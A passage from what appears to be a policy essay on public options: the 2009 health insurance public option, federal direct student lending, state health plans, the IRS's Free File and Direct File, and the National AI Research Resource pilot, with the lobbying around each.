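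*The Irony of Health Care's Public Option* argues that the plan could have turned out in only two ways. With Medicare's rates, it would have been so much better than its rivals that everybody on the exchanges would eventually have joined, and it would no longer have been an option. Without them, few people would have noticed any difference. The CBO's July estimate is evidence against this, because it projected that a public plan would be 10 percent cheaper and still get only a third of the customers. But the CBO said the estimate had "an unusually high degree of uncertainty", and no such plan ever opened.

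Hospitals, doctors and drug companies stood to lose as much as insurers did from a public plan that paid Medicare's rates. Together they demanded that a public plan compete without Medicare's existing advantages. They were partly right, because Medicare's rates reflect the power of a huge buyer as well as good management, so a plan that used them would be a poor measure of how well private insurers were run. But patients would benefit from lower prices whatever the reason for them. The House bill already required the public plan to cover its costs from premiums and repay its start-up money, which answered the usual complaint about subsidy.

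The most influential objection in the House came from Democrats with rural districts, who said that Medicare already paid their doctors too little. Many of them belonged to the Blue Dogs, a group of fiscally conservative Democrats. During the summer the Energy and Commerce Committee adopted an amendment they favored, which replaced Medicare's rates with negotiated ones and would cost the government $85 billion more.

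House Speaker Nancy Pelosi used the CBO's figures to try to reverse the change. In October the CBO estimated that the whole bill would cost $871 billion over ten years with Medicare's rates, under Obama's limit of $900 billion. Pelosi told colleagues she had 200 of the 218 votes she needed, according to California Healthline's *Pelosi Uses New Cost Projections To Argue for 'Robust' Public Plan*. Moderates had suggested a compromise in which Medicare's rates would take effect only if negotiation saved too little. Pelosi never got the other 18 votes, and the House passed the plan with negotiated rates. KFF Health News' *House Lawmakers Laud New CBO Score Of $871 Billion* reported that to keep that version under $900 billion, leaders had to expand Medicaid, the cheaper public insurance for the poor, further and make the basic benefits less generous.

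### The insurers' money and the sixtieth vote

In August 2009 the insurers' trade association gave $86.2 million to the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's biggest business lobby. The payment exceeded the association's budget for the previous year and made up 40 percent of what the Chamber spent in 2009. Armstrong (2010), in *Insurers Gave U.S. Chamber $86 Million Used to Oppose Obama's Health Law*, traced it through tax records that list the amounts of such gifts but not the donors' names. The Chamber said the money paid for advertisements, polling and grass-roots events against the bill. The association gave the Chamber another $16.2 million in 2010.

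The insurers were negotiating with Democrats at the time. Trevor Potter, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, said that going through the Chamber "enables you to have it both ways", because the criticism seemed to come from business in general. An earlier report, relayed in KFF Health News' *Major Insurers Funded Chamber Of Commerce Ads Attacking Health Bills*, had named six companies, including Aetna, Cigna and UnitedHealth, as the source of $10 million to $20 million for the ads.

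By Olson's logic, the sum looks small. If the July plan had enrolled 11 million people at $5,000 each, roughly what an employer's plan for a single worker cost in 2009, it would have taken in $55 billion a year. The $86.2 million is less than 0.2 percent of that. The money went toward opposing the whole bill, however, so nobody can say how much of it the insurers spent because of the public option. They also had reasons to want parts of the law, which would require most people to buy insurance and help many of them pay for it.

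The public option was popular throughout. Polls in 2009 found that people objected less to a requirement to buy insurance if they could choose a plan like Medicare. Ten years later, researchers brought 523 voters to Dallas for three days of discussion, and support for letting everyone buy such a plan rose from 67 to 71 percent.

Senate Democrats needed all sixty of their votes to end a Republican filibuster, so each of the sixty senators had a veto. Harry Reid, the majority leader, announced that his bill would include a public option. Joe Lieberman of Connecticut, a moderate friendly to the insurance industry, insisted that Reid remove it, and within a few weeks he did. Halpin and Harbage (2010), in *The Origins And Demise Of The Public Option*, also point to weak support among moderate Democrats, so Lieberman was probably not the only obstacle. Instead of a public option, the moderates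 got money for new non-profit insurance cooperatives, most of which later failed.

### Student loans, 1993 to 2007

Student lending had a working public option by then. Since 1965 the government had guaranteed student loans made by private lenders, covering nearly all the losses from defaults and paying the lenders a subsidy. In 1993 President Clinton proposed to replace this with *direct lending*, in which the government lends Treasury money and hires contractors to collect the payments. The Clinton White House (1993) expected direct loans to make up 4 percent of new lending in the first year, 25 percent in the second and eventually all of it, and expected the change to save $4.3 billion by 1998.

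The lenders could not stop the programme, so they worked to limit its size. A Senate draft required direct loans to make up at least 50 percent of lending after four years. To win Republican votes, Democrats on the committee turned the 50 percent minimum into a maximum. Every Republican on the committee then voted for the bill, Education Week (1993) reported, while two Democrats, Tom Harkin and Paul Wellstone, withdrew their support. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the industry had spent huge sums on the fight and was already planning its next round of lobbying. *Lawmakers Back Off Direct Student-Loan Proposal* (Pitsch, 1993) reported that the final deal phased in direct loans over five years and let banks keep lending alongside them.

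Direct lending began with 105 colleges in 1994, and even its opponents conceded that the Education Department had run the first year well. By 1995 direct lending had about a third of the market. Republicans, who now controlled Congress, proposed to cap it at 40 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP Proposal Would Limit Direct Student Loan Program*.

They also changed how Congress counted its cost. The old rules left the expense of running direct loans out of the programme's cost but counted some of the equivalent payments to private lenders. Both sides agreed that this made direct lending look less expensive than it was, Education Week (1995) reported. The new rules corrected the error but also charged all the administrative costs, including one-off ones, to the year in which they arose. According to Education Week, this change allowed Republicans to claim that abolishing direct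 loans would save money. Critics of the TVA had similarly disputed its accounts, in that case over the cost of a dam.

Congress never imposed the 40 percent cap, but in 1998 it repealed the plan to phase in direct loans, and the two programmes continued side by side. Each college chose which one to join, and both offered students essentially the same loans on terms that Congress largely set. So the public option could do little to lower the price, and private lenders competed for colleges instead of for students.

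In 2007 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, revealed that some lenders paid colleges a share of the loans their students took out, and that some financial aid officers owned stock in a lender they recommended. Sallie Mae and Citibank each agreed to pay $2 million into a fund to educate students about borrowing. Congress cut lenders' subsidies that September and restricted their dealings with colleges the following year.

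### The lenders run out of money

The smaller subsidies and the 2008 financial crisis then made it hard for lenders to raise money for new loans, so Congress passed an emergency law to let the government finance them. The law financed about 80 percent of new guaranteed loans in fiscal year 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The SAFRA Act*. Private lenders made $67 billion of loans that year, and the government lent $42.3 billion directly. If the 80 percent applies to the dollar amounts, public money funded about 88 percent of all new federal student loans. George Miller, who chaired the House education committee, asked, "Why are we paying people to lend the government's money?"

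Colleges had begun moving to direct loans before Congress acted. By May 2009, all but 162 of the colleges using guaranteed loans had approval to switch. The Education Department expected to lend $88.4 billion directly in fiscal 2010, compared with $35.4 billion through private lenders, though new guaranteed loans ended three months before the fiscal year did.

The switch by colleges reduced the saving that Congress could claim. In July 2009 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that ending guaranteed loans would save $86.8 billion over about ten years. By the final vote the figure was $61 billion, partly because colleges that had already switched were saving the Treasury money without a new law. In March 2010 the CBO reported that the saving was smaller but still significant at *fair value*, which counts the extra return that private investors would demand for bearing the risk.

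Congress spent $36 billion of the money on Pell grants, which help students from poor families. The administration warned that without the law the maximum grant would fall from $5,550 to about $2,150 and some 500,000 students would lose their grants. The act passed the Senate by 56 votes to 43 and the House by 220 to 207, with no Republican votes. Herszenhorn and Lewin (2010), in *Student Loan Overhaul Approved by Congress*, called its passage the end of "one of the fiercest lobbying fights in Washington".

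### Why the banks lost and the insurers won

Senate procedure explains much of why the student loan act passed and the public insurer failed. The loan act went through *reconciliation*, a process for budget bills that a simple majority of the Senate can pass. It received 56 votes, none of them Republican, so it would have failed under the sixty-vote rule that stopped the public insurer. Reconciliation bills may contain only provisions that change federal spending or revenue, and the Senate removed two clauses from the loan act that didn't. A public insurer paying Medicare's rates would have had a strong case for inclusion in such a bill because of its $110 billion of savings. The version with negotiated rates had a weaker case. Its supporters asked for a reconciliation vote in early 2010, but the leadership never held one, so it is impossible to know whether fifty senators supported the plan.

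Insurers collected premiums from tens of millions of customers and would have carried on doing so whatever Congress decided. The student lenders' business depended on a federal guarantee, a federal subsidy and, after 2008, federal money, so Congress could end it by withdrawing that support. The lenders were also concentrated in a few places. Ben Nelson of Nebraska, where the lender Nelnet has its headquarters, was one of the few Democrats to vote no. Hospitals, by contrast, are in every congressional district, and most of a public insurer's savings would have come out of hospitals' and doctors' incomes.

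Direct lending had also been running for sixteen years, and its savings had obvious recipients in colleges and students. They knew what they would lose if the bill failed, which gave the measure organised support that a new public option usually lacks. The public insurer's savings would have gone towards the general cost of the health bill.

Despite losing, many lenders kept earning money as contractors, collecting payments on the government's loans, and they still made private student loans without a guarantee. Their defeat ended the public option in the strict sense, because a student who wants a federal loan can no longer choose a private lender.

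Direct lending has saved less than first projected, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Why Did the Federal Government Get Involved in Student Loans*. The foundation also says direct lending made it easier to give borrowers relief, as when the government paused interest and payments during the pandemic, and relief costs money. By mid-2026, 38.3 million people owed $1.6 trillion in direct loans, about $42,000 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Student Loans Made Through the William D. Ford Federal Direct Loan* report.

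### Washington, Colorado and Nevada

Three states have since created what they call public options for health insurance. In all three, private insurers sell the plans on terms that the state sets, so these programs are closer to price regulation than to a public seller.

Washington State passed the first public option law in 2019. An early draft would have paid doctors and hospitals at Medicare's rates. After they objected, legislators raised the limit to 160 percent of Medicare's rates on average. Many hospitals still refused to join, and in 2021, the first year of coverage, the plans were available in only about half the state's counties. Fewer than 1 percent of the exchange's customers chose one. That year the legislature required hospitals that treat publicly insured patients to accept at least one of the plans wherever residents would otherwise have none.

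Colorado learned from this and passed a law in 2021 requiring private insurers to offer a standard plan from 2023 and cut its premium by 15 percent over three years, after allowing for medical inflation. If an insurer misses its target, the state can hold a hearing and set what hospitals receive, though usually no lower than 155 percent of Medicare's rates. An earlier draft would have created a non-profit public insurer if the companies failed, but legislators dropped that provision. For 2025, nearly half the people who bought insurance on Colorado's exchange chose one of these plans. Most insurers had missed the early premium targets, however, so the enrolment is better evidence that the plans were easy to find and buy than that they were cheap.

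Nevada's public option plans went on sale for 2026. The state required companies seeking its large Medicaid contracts to bid to offer one, and required doctors and hospitals that accept Medicaid or the state employee health plan to join at least one of the plans' networks. These rules gave Nevada a way to bring in both insurers and hospitals, which Washington State lacked at first.

### The argument in 2026

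A federal public option for health insurance is under discussion again. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, partly because of anger over the cost of health care (CBS News, *Midterm wave sets a course for "Medicare for All" fight*, 2026). Some of the new members promised voters universal public insurance (Rovner, *'Medicare for All' Is Back on Drawing Board*, 2026). Medicare for All would replace nearly all private insurance with one public plan, so it is not a public option. President Trump can veto either idea until January 2029, so the argument is about what the next Democratic president should try to pass.

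*Medicare for Americans Is the Revolutionary Healthcare Plan We Need* (Majority Democrats and Feldman, 2026) proposes a government plan that every American could choose, including people who now get insurance at work. The government would automatically enrol people on low incomes and restore the larger subsidies that expired at the end of 2025. This is far broader than the 2009 plan, which most workers could not have joined. Hacker had come to a similar view by 2021, writing "Small public option, small effects". He also worked on an earlier bill that let employers buy into the public plan.

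Critics on the left call the public option a way to protect insurers, Common Dreams reported in *Critics Say 'Medicare for Americans' Is Corporate Democrats' Latest Way of 'Protecting'* (2026). Jacobin's *Enough With the "Public Option" Already* (2026) argues that the idea is a delay tactic, that the newest versions would make the public plan imitate private ones, and that the fight over details will give the industry another decade or two. *Fools Gold* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, adds that a public option would neither cover everybody nor lower costs.

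The events of 2009 partly support this. Congress removed the rule that would have made the plan cheaper, and what was left closely resembled a private insurer. But insurers were paying the Chamber of Commerce $86.2 million and urging Congress to drop the public plan, so it is hard to believe that the industry welcomes the idea as a delay.

Kinnucan (2026), in *It's the Prices*, disagrees with both camps. He thinks critics are wrong to call a public option trivial, because one that paid Medicare's prices would be perhaps 30 percent cheaper than private insurance and would attract tens of millions of people. On an employer's family plan, which now costs over $28,000 a year, 30 percent is about $8,400. That money would come out of the incomes of hospitals, doctors and drug companies, and Kinnucan expects them to fight a public option as hard as they would fight Medicare for All. He calls the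 public option "an attempt to carry out price regulation by indirection" and would rather argue for regulating prices openly.

Kinnucan's 30 percent gap is three times the one the CBO estimated in 2009. Private prices have risen much faster than Medicare's over the past forty years, which explains some of the difference. The CBO also allowed for sicker members, looser control of treatment and doctors who would refuse to take part, all of which a new plan would face. Kinnucan's political point holds even at 10 percent, because the lower payment rates that make a public plan cheaper are also why hospitals oppose it. Washington had to set its limit as high as 160 percent to get a bill past them, and many hospitals turned that down too.

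## Free tax filing: from Free File to Direct File

Insurers and student lenders had to fight a public competitor in Congress. Tax-software companies had better protection because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had promised them in writing that it would not build one. The promise lasted from 2002 to 2019. The IRS later built Direct File, a filing tool that ran for two tax seasons before the Trump administration shut it down. Tax filing is the closest of these precedents to an AI model because the product is software, which costs a lot to write but little to provide to each additional user.

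### A promise not to compete

*The Future of Tax Filing* (Zucker 2026) recounts that the Bush administration proposed a free public tool for filing taxes online in 2001. Zucker worked on Direct File, so his history is well informed but not neutral. Eight conservative House members warned the administration in a letter that the tool would be illegal. Their leader, Randy Cunningham, represented the California district that was home to Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. The online magazine Defector reports that tax-software lobbyists had stirred up the House members, and that the IRS, short of money and afraid of retaliation, chose to negotiate.

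Under the 2002 agreement, a group of companies called the Free File Alliance agreed to offer free tax software to at least 60 percent of taxpayers. In return, the IRS would "not compete with the Consortium in providing free, online tax return preparation", according to the text quoted by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. The Justice Department's antitrust division reviewed the deal and said it did not intend to challenge it at that time.

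Free File still exists, and the Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) describes its current terms. The IRS and the companies set an income limit each year so that about 70 percent of taxpayers qualify. For the 2025 season it was $84,000. Each company may add its own conditions, such as an age limit, as long as the companies together cover everyone under the income limit. The companies receive no payment and may not sell extras, but they may charge for a state tax return. Filers have to start from the IRS website, and the IRS alone is responsible for advertising the programme.

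A company therefore earned little or nothing from a Free File customer, who might otherwise have bought its software. The IRS's promise held no matter how few people used the programme, so the companies did best if Free File existed but hardly anyone found it. This is a clear case of *co-option*, in which incumbents accept a public programme on terms that make them its suppliers or limit its scope.

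Five million people used Free File in 2005, its best year, according to *Free File Case Study* (2022), from Georgetown University. Ten years later the number had halved, and by 2020 only 3 percent of taxpayers used it. The study notes that the programme worked very well for the companies in one respect, because it stopped the government from considering a service of its own.

### The hidden page

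In April 2019 ProPublica reported that companies were hiding their free versions from online searches. Intuit had added code to TurboTax's Free File page to keep it out of search engines such as Google. ProPublica also obtained internal documents describing an "anti-encroachment" strategy against government tax software, with Free File at its centre. Plans for 2014–15 included paying for opinion pieces in African American and Latino media.

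The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) then measured how many people had paid without needing to. In the 2019 season, 34.5 million people who qualified for Free File used commercial preparers outside the programme. Of these, 20.4 million filed free anyway and 14.1 million paid. About 9 million of those who paid said they had not known about Free File or how to reach it. The IRS had also advertised the programme badly, so these figures can't show how many would have found it if the companies had left their pages visible.

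Attorneys general from all 50 states later investigated Intuit's advertising, and in 2022 the company agreed to pay $141 million. The settlement also bars Intuit from rejoining Free File.

The companies had nearly made the arrangement permanent in April 2019, when the House voted unanimously to write Free File into law. ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship*, a database of federal disclosures, shows that Intuit's lobbyists had worked on two earlier bills on the subject, from 2016 and 2017. The 2019 bill lost momentum after the news reports. In December the IRS and the Alliance removed the IRS's promise not to compete from their agreement, though the agency still had to tell the companies if it planned a rival product.

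### Why the companies' exit helped

The IRS was slow to use its new freedom. Officials feared that any move towards a public tool would make the companies leave Free File, and that fewer people could then file free in the short run. Zucker describes the subject as a "third rail" inside the agency.

H&R Block, the big chain of tax preparers, left Free File anyway in June 2020, and Intuit followed in July 2021. Without the promise, the companies had much less to gain from staying. Free File lost about a million returns the season after Intuit left, but the IRS no longer had to worry about driving the company away. Zucker thinks a public tool was more or less unthinkable at the agency until then.

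The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 gave the IRS $15 million to study a public filing tool and report to Congress. A government technology team built a working prototype during the study. Lobbyists spent those months attacking the outside reviewers as left-leaning, and the prototype did not leak until the day before the IRS published its report in May 2023. The Treasury told the IRS the day the report came out to run a pilot.

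The secrecy delayed the opposition, but it also kept the plans from possible allies. State tax departments first heard about them in June 2023, for a launch the following winter. These departments mattered because Direct File prepared only federal returns, and filers in most states also need a state return. Four states with an income tax took part in the pilot, alongside eight that don't tax wages.

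The Alliance still had influence over the other states. According to the Treasury's report, it offers a state's residents free state returns only if the state does not run a competing programme. Zucker says the Alliance warned states that their residents might lose this benefit if the state joined Direct File. A version of the promise not to compete therefore survived in the states after it was dropped from the federal agreement.

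### Two seasons

Direct File covered simple returns. It accepted wages, Social Security and unemployment benefits, and later retirement income, but not self-employment income or itemised deductions. The figures below come from the Treasury's report and from TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026).

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 season |
|---|---|---|
| States | 12 | 25 |
| Eligible taxpayers (IRS estimate) | 19 million | 32 million |
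| Registered | 423,000 | 751,000 |
| Returns accepted | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Accepted returns as a share of those eligible | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Share of submissions rejected | 27% | 12% |
| Reported cost | $31.8 million | $41 million |
| Cost per accepted return | $226 | $138 |

The Treasury judged Direct File a failure because it handled 0.2 percent of the 146 million federal returns and cost at least $138 per return it handled, while Free File reached far more people at almost no cost to the government. In its report, the Treasury also complained that the project took IRS staff away from other work.

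The cost per return is a weak argument against Direct File, because most of the cost was fixed. In 2023 the IRS forecast $9 to $16 a return, but only for 5 million users or more. Its estimates for different numbers of users fit a fixed cost of about $25 million a year for a basic tool, or $35 million for one covering more kinds of return, plus $8 or $9 for each return. At 296,531 returns, that comes to $92 each for the basic tool and $127 for the broader one. So Direct File cost roughly what the IRS would have predicted for so few users.

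Defenders prefer a smaller figure. Moynihan's *What the death of Direct File tells us about state capacity* puts the cost at $16 million in the final year and compares this with the $290 and 13 hours that the average American spends on filing. TIGTA put the cost at $16.2 million from October 2024 to the end of May 2025, compared with a forecast of $61.2 million for the full fiscal year. But spending was lower partly because there were fewer users to support, and partly because an order in mid-March to stop developing the tool left most of a $30 million engineering and design budget unspent. The $41 million presumably includes earlier work that the $16.2 million leaves out. Both figures omit the help that Direct File got from other parts of the IRS.

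The amount users saved is also uncertain. A senator said in a floor speech in the Congressional Record (2026) that users saved $160 on average. If everyone who filed through the tool in 2025 would otherwise have paid that much, they saved $47 million, slightly more than the programme cost. If only 41 percent would have paid, as among people eligible for Free File in the 2019 figures, the saving falls to about $19 million. With 5 million users, the comparison between savings and cost would be very different, since each extra return costs so little.

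### Why so few people used it

Free File had 2.7 million users in the 2025 season out of 98 million who qualified, or about 2.8 percent, three times Direct File's 0.9 percent. The Treasury closed Direct File and promised to promote Free File. Free File had been running for 22 years, while Direct File was in its second season and available in only half the states. Direct File's newness doesn't fully explain its lower take-up, though, because Free File reached its peak of 5 million users in its third season.

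Direct File's managers told TIGTA that the tool was held back because media outlets reported in February 2025 that the government had abolished it, and because the IRS did little outreach. The confusion was odd, since the new Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had promised at his confirmation hearing that the tool would operate that season, according to Brookings. Zucker says the administration let people believe the tool was gone.

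That probably reduced the number of people who used the programme, but it can't explain most of the gap. Take-up was even lower in 2024, when press coverage was friendly and the Biden administration was in charge. In an IRS survey that year, only 19 percent of taxpayers had heard of the tool.

Of the 751,000 people who registered for Direct File in 2025, 59 percent did not file through it. Some found they were ineligible because of their state or type of income, and others hit technical faults. Nobody knows how many left because they disliked it, because the IRS did not survey the people who gave up. This weakens the best-known statistic in its favour, cited by Smith and Zucker (2026) in *Reviving Direct File*, that 94 percent of users rated it excellent or above average. The free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance says in *This Tax Day, Direct File Should Stay Dead* that it obtained over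 450 pages of users' comments and found that the IRS had played down the complaints.

A 2023 survey of 1,000 taxpayers by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, suggests that people would switch from their current tax software to avoid a fee or the work of filing, but that few would switch just because the government ran the service. For a simple return, if their current software were free and had the same features, 48 percent would stay with it, 15 percent would choose Direct File and 37 percent would want the IRS to fill in the return for them. For a complicated return, with their current software costing $80, 70 percent would choose Direct File. Only in January 2025 did Direct File begin to import wage data that the IRS already held.

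A public option can hold down private prices even when few people use it, so low take-up doesn't prove that Direct File was useless. But there is little evidence that Direct File held prices down. According to Roosevelt Forward's *How the Trump Administration Made Tax Filing Harder—and More Profitable*, Intuit lost a million users of its free software in 2024 but did not publicly blame Direct File. Even if every pilot user had come from Intuit, they would account for only a seventh of the loss. The article also reports that shares in Intuit and H&R Block fell after the November 2024 election, when the planned Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, floated a free filing app. Investors evidently thought a government app could hurt the companies.

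### The closure

In December 2024, 29 House Republicans asked Donald Trump to end Direct File on his first day in office. The order to stop work came in March 2025, while people were still filing. In *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, Moynihan (2026) attributes the order to Sam Corcos, a DOGE official, and says, citing *WIRED*, that Corcos gave it after meeting tax industry representatives.

House Republicans also included a clause to end the programme in their big budget bill, as Shaw (2025) reported in *GOP Moves to Kill Direct File Following Intuit's Lobbying Surge*. The Senate removed the clause under the same reconciliation rule that had trimmed the student loan act. Congress instead paid $15 million for a report on replacing Direct File. The Treasury finished the report on 2 October 2025 and announced in it that the IRS would suspend the tool. States learned in November that Direct File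 would not return for 2026.

The industry argued that Direct File was "unnecessary, costly and unauthorized", as David Ransom, a lobbyist for a trade group that includes Intuit and H&R Block, put it in a quote published by NOTUS. The claim that it was unauthorized has some force. Congress had paid for a study, and the Treasury launched the service without a further vote, which also meant that a later administration could end it without one. The claim that it was unnecessary is harder to defend, because 14 million people who qualified for free software had paid to file in a single year. The industry claims that companies prepare over 25 million free returns a year outside Free File, but the IRS doesn't collect the data to check this.

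### What the lobbying did

Press reports give very different totals for the industry's lobbying. An Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2023) counted $39.3 million since 2006, including $25.6 million from Intuit and $9.6 million from H&R Block. According to another Fortune (2023) story, that total also covers groups that supported free filing. The largest figure, $103 million for Intuit and H&R Block since 2003, appears in AllMind AI's *How a free tax filing system from the government*, a summary of a news article. The longer period explains only part of the gap of over $60 million. It adds six years, 2003 to 2005 and 2023 to 2025, which would account for $42 million if the two firms spent about $7 million a year, as they did in 2025. The Associated Press probably also counted a narrower set of filings.

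Lobbying filings don't show how much the companies spent against Direct File, because federal law doesn't require lobbyists to divide their spending by issue. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) filed in July by one of Intuit's outside firms lists a bill to revive Direct File as the last of six tax matters, and also covers cybersecurity rules, electronic payments and AI for small businesses. A record from the U.S. Senate (2026) shows that another firm received $30,000 from Intuit for the same three months, as a single sum. The filings therefore don't support the claim in *The Nation* that Intuit spent $3.8 million in 2025 to abolish Direct File.

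Intuit's lobbying spending also hardly changed between its defeat and its victory. The big change in those years was that Republicans won the White House and Congress. More Perfect Union's *TurboTax's Intuit Spent Record Amount Fighting IRS Direct File—and Failed* puts the spending at just over $3.5 million for 2022 and nearly $3.8 million for what appears to be 2023, when the Treasury ordered the pilot. Shaw reports $3.72 million for 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Prep, GOP-Aligned Groups Lobby to End IRS' Direct File* (2025), drawing on federal disclosures, reports about $3 million for the first nine months of 2025.

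The record for 2002 is much clearer. The companies got a written promise, Intuit described Free File in internal documents as a defence against government software, and the government stayed out of the market for two decades. In an internal slide about proposals for IRS software, Intuit boasted that "All were stopped", according to ProPublica.

The link between industry lobbying and the closure of Direct File in 2025 is an inference. According to Public Citizen's *House Republicans do the Bidding of Big Tax Prep*, the 29 House members who wrote to Trump had received $1.8 million over their careers from opponents of Direct File, an average of about $62,000 each. Intuit also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to The American Prospect. The reported meeting before the stop order is stronger evidence than either, because it connects the industry to the person who made the decision.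 But Zucker, who has every reason to blame the industry, also says that the administration wanted to shrink the government, and the IRS in particular. The administration might well have closed Direct File without any lobbying.

### After Direct File

Use of Free File was up 4 percent by 10 April 2026, in the first filing season after Direct File ended, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-Private Sector Program Filing Up After Agency-Run Site Axed* (2026). Based on the previous year's 2.7 million users, the increase is about 108,000 people, roughly a third of the number who had filed through Direct File.

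In March 2026, 160 lawmakers introduced a bill to bring Direct File back. The bill would also forbid agreements that, like the one made in 2002, stop the government from offering filing software, and it would cancel any that exist, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Mike Crapo, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, blocked the bill on 15 April, according to Signegy's blog post *Tax Day Floor Vote* (2026). Crapo argued that Direct File duplicated other free options and that the IRS should not compete with private companies. The Democrats' victory in November improves the bill's chances in Congress, but Trump could still veto it.

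Senator Elizabeth Warren had predicted that the companies would raise prices once Direct File was gone. Instead, in October 2026 Intuit relaunched Credit Karma Tax, which offers free federal filing for returns of any complexity and charges $15 for a state return (Bramwell, 2026, *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax*). The product is part of Credit Karma, Intuit's personal finance service, and eligible users can get their refunds up to five days early through a Credit Karma account (Bacudo, 2026, *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing*). Intuit may hope to make money from these customers in other ways. The original Credit Karma Tax, launched in 2017, was free because it made money from users' data, which Free File's terms prohibited.

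Fear of a revived Direct File may have influenced the new price, but ordinary competition may have too. The original product was free before Direct File existed and now belongs to a rival, Cash App.

The code is still online in the IRS's *Direct File* repository, and Smith and Zucker think a new administration could relaunch the tool within weeks. It would have to update the code for later tax laws and find people to run it. Most of the team left the government soon after the stop order. An IRS employee told Moynihan that the departures surprised Corcos, who wanted to know who would do the work.

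## The National AI Research Resource and its corporate suppliers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the government's main public computing programme for AI, offers American researchers and teachers free computing time, data and access to AI models. It is a baseline option for people who can't afford commercial computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, leads it. Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have given their products to the programme, whereas Intuit and H&R Block spent two decades trying to keep the government out of tax software.

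### The plan and the pilot

In 2020 Congress told NSF to set up a task force of 12 people, drawn equally from universities, government and private organisations. The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Federal agencies would spend $2.25 billion of that on computers, data and software, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart. The resources bought in each round would stay in use for six years. An independent organisation would run the service for $55 million to $65 million a year but would not own most of the computers.

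The task force wanted the resource to have both *capacity*, meaning room for many users, and *capability*, meaning enough computing power for one user to train a very demanding model. Capacity is easier to build on a small budget because an agency can add it a few machines at a time, while training a large model requires thousands of chips at once.

NSF opened a pilot of the resource in January 2024, after an executive order from President Biden. According to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*, planners expected tens of millions of dollars from federal agencies over two years and a similar amount from the private sector. Nvidia promised $30 million, including $24 million of computing time, and Microsoft promised $20 million of credits on Azure, its cloud service. FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot* reported that some contributors, including OpenAI, restricted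 their contributions to specific uses. In 2025 Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, added a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia also contributed $77 million, alongside $75 million from NSF, to a separate project in which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI is building open models for science.

President Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the pilot, which was due to end in January 2026. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the award is $35 million over five years and that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The centre will run a single website for applications, support users and coordinate the suppliers. NSF had asked bidders for a "lean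 and sustainable" operation, and the $7 million a year it awarded is about an eighth of what the task force estimated this work would cost.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes projects as different as a model that identifies farm pests, which researchers trained on 134 million captioned images, and software that plans radiotherapy for cervical cancer. In another project, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that an attacker could get AI coding assistants to hide malicious code in their output. A company that sells such assistants has less reason than a university to publish such a result.

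### How an allocation works

Applicants must work in the United States for a university, a non-profit organisation, a government body, or a small company that has a federal grant. They write a proposal of up to three pages explaining the project and justifying the computing time they want. For the first round, reviewers considered how ready the project was, whether its method would work, how much it needed advanced computing, and whether the team had the experience to use those computing resources. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says people who apply by the 15th of a month usually get a decision by the end of the next month. Awards last 12 months, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) explains that a team that only wants to try something out can send a short description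 and get a small, capped award within two weeks.

Applicants choose from a catalogue or let the programme choose for them. Slides from March 2026, on the website of the Information Sciences Institute in California, and ACCESS's *CloudBank* page show the main kinds of award:

| What a project gets | Who supplies it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Time on federally funded supercomputers | University and national laboratory centres | Free for the length of the award |
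| Donated cloud time | Microsoft, IBM and partners, Voltage Park (Nvidia, Amazon and Google "on pause") | Until the supplier's donation runs out |
| Money for cloud computing | CloudBank, an NSF service | Dollars to spend at Amazon, Google, IBM or Microsoft |
| Use of AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Groq and SambaNova | Each supplier can set its own conditions |
| A "Deep Partnership" | Microsoft | Up to $3.5 million in credits in 2025–26 for drug discovery, new materials or chip design |

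NAIRR doesn't pay for the research itself, so applicants need a grant or other income to cover salaries. This favours people who already have funding, although the programme is meant to widen access. Applicants may ask for any amount of computing time. If the supplier they chose has too little, the programme moves them to another. Suppliers can set their own rules on eligibility, privacy and security, so a team with hospital records has to check whether each supplier will protect the records adequately.

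### Against one data centre

Many of the pilot's computers were NSF systems that existed before it began, according to *The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Three of the federally funded machines in the March 2026 slides, at the University of Illinois, Purdue and the University of Texas, have 512 Nvidia A100 chips and 400 smaller A40s between them. Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, started with 100,000 H100s, a newer and faster chip. Even if NAIRR had ten times as many chips as those three machines, it would have fewer than a tenth as many as Colossus had when it opened, and companies have since built much larger sites. Voltage Park's million hours would run 114 H100s for a year, or all the chips Colossus opened with for ten hours.

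The full plan would not have closed the gap either. Its $2.25 billion is about 2 percent of the $100 billion data centres that Dean Ball described. NAIRR can help someone adapt an existing model, test one for flaws or train a small one, but it can't support the public frontier model that Klein, Sitaraman and Pascal wanted.

### The money and the law

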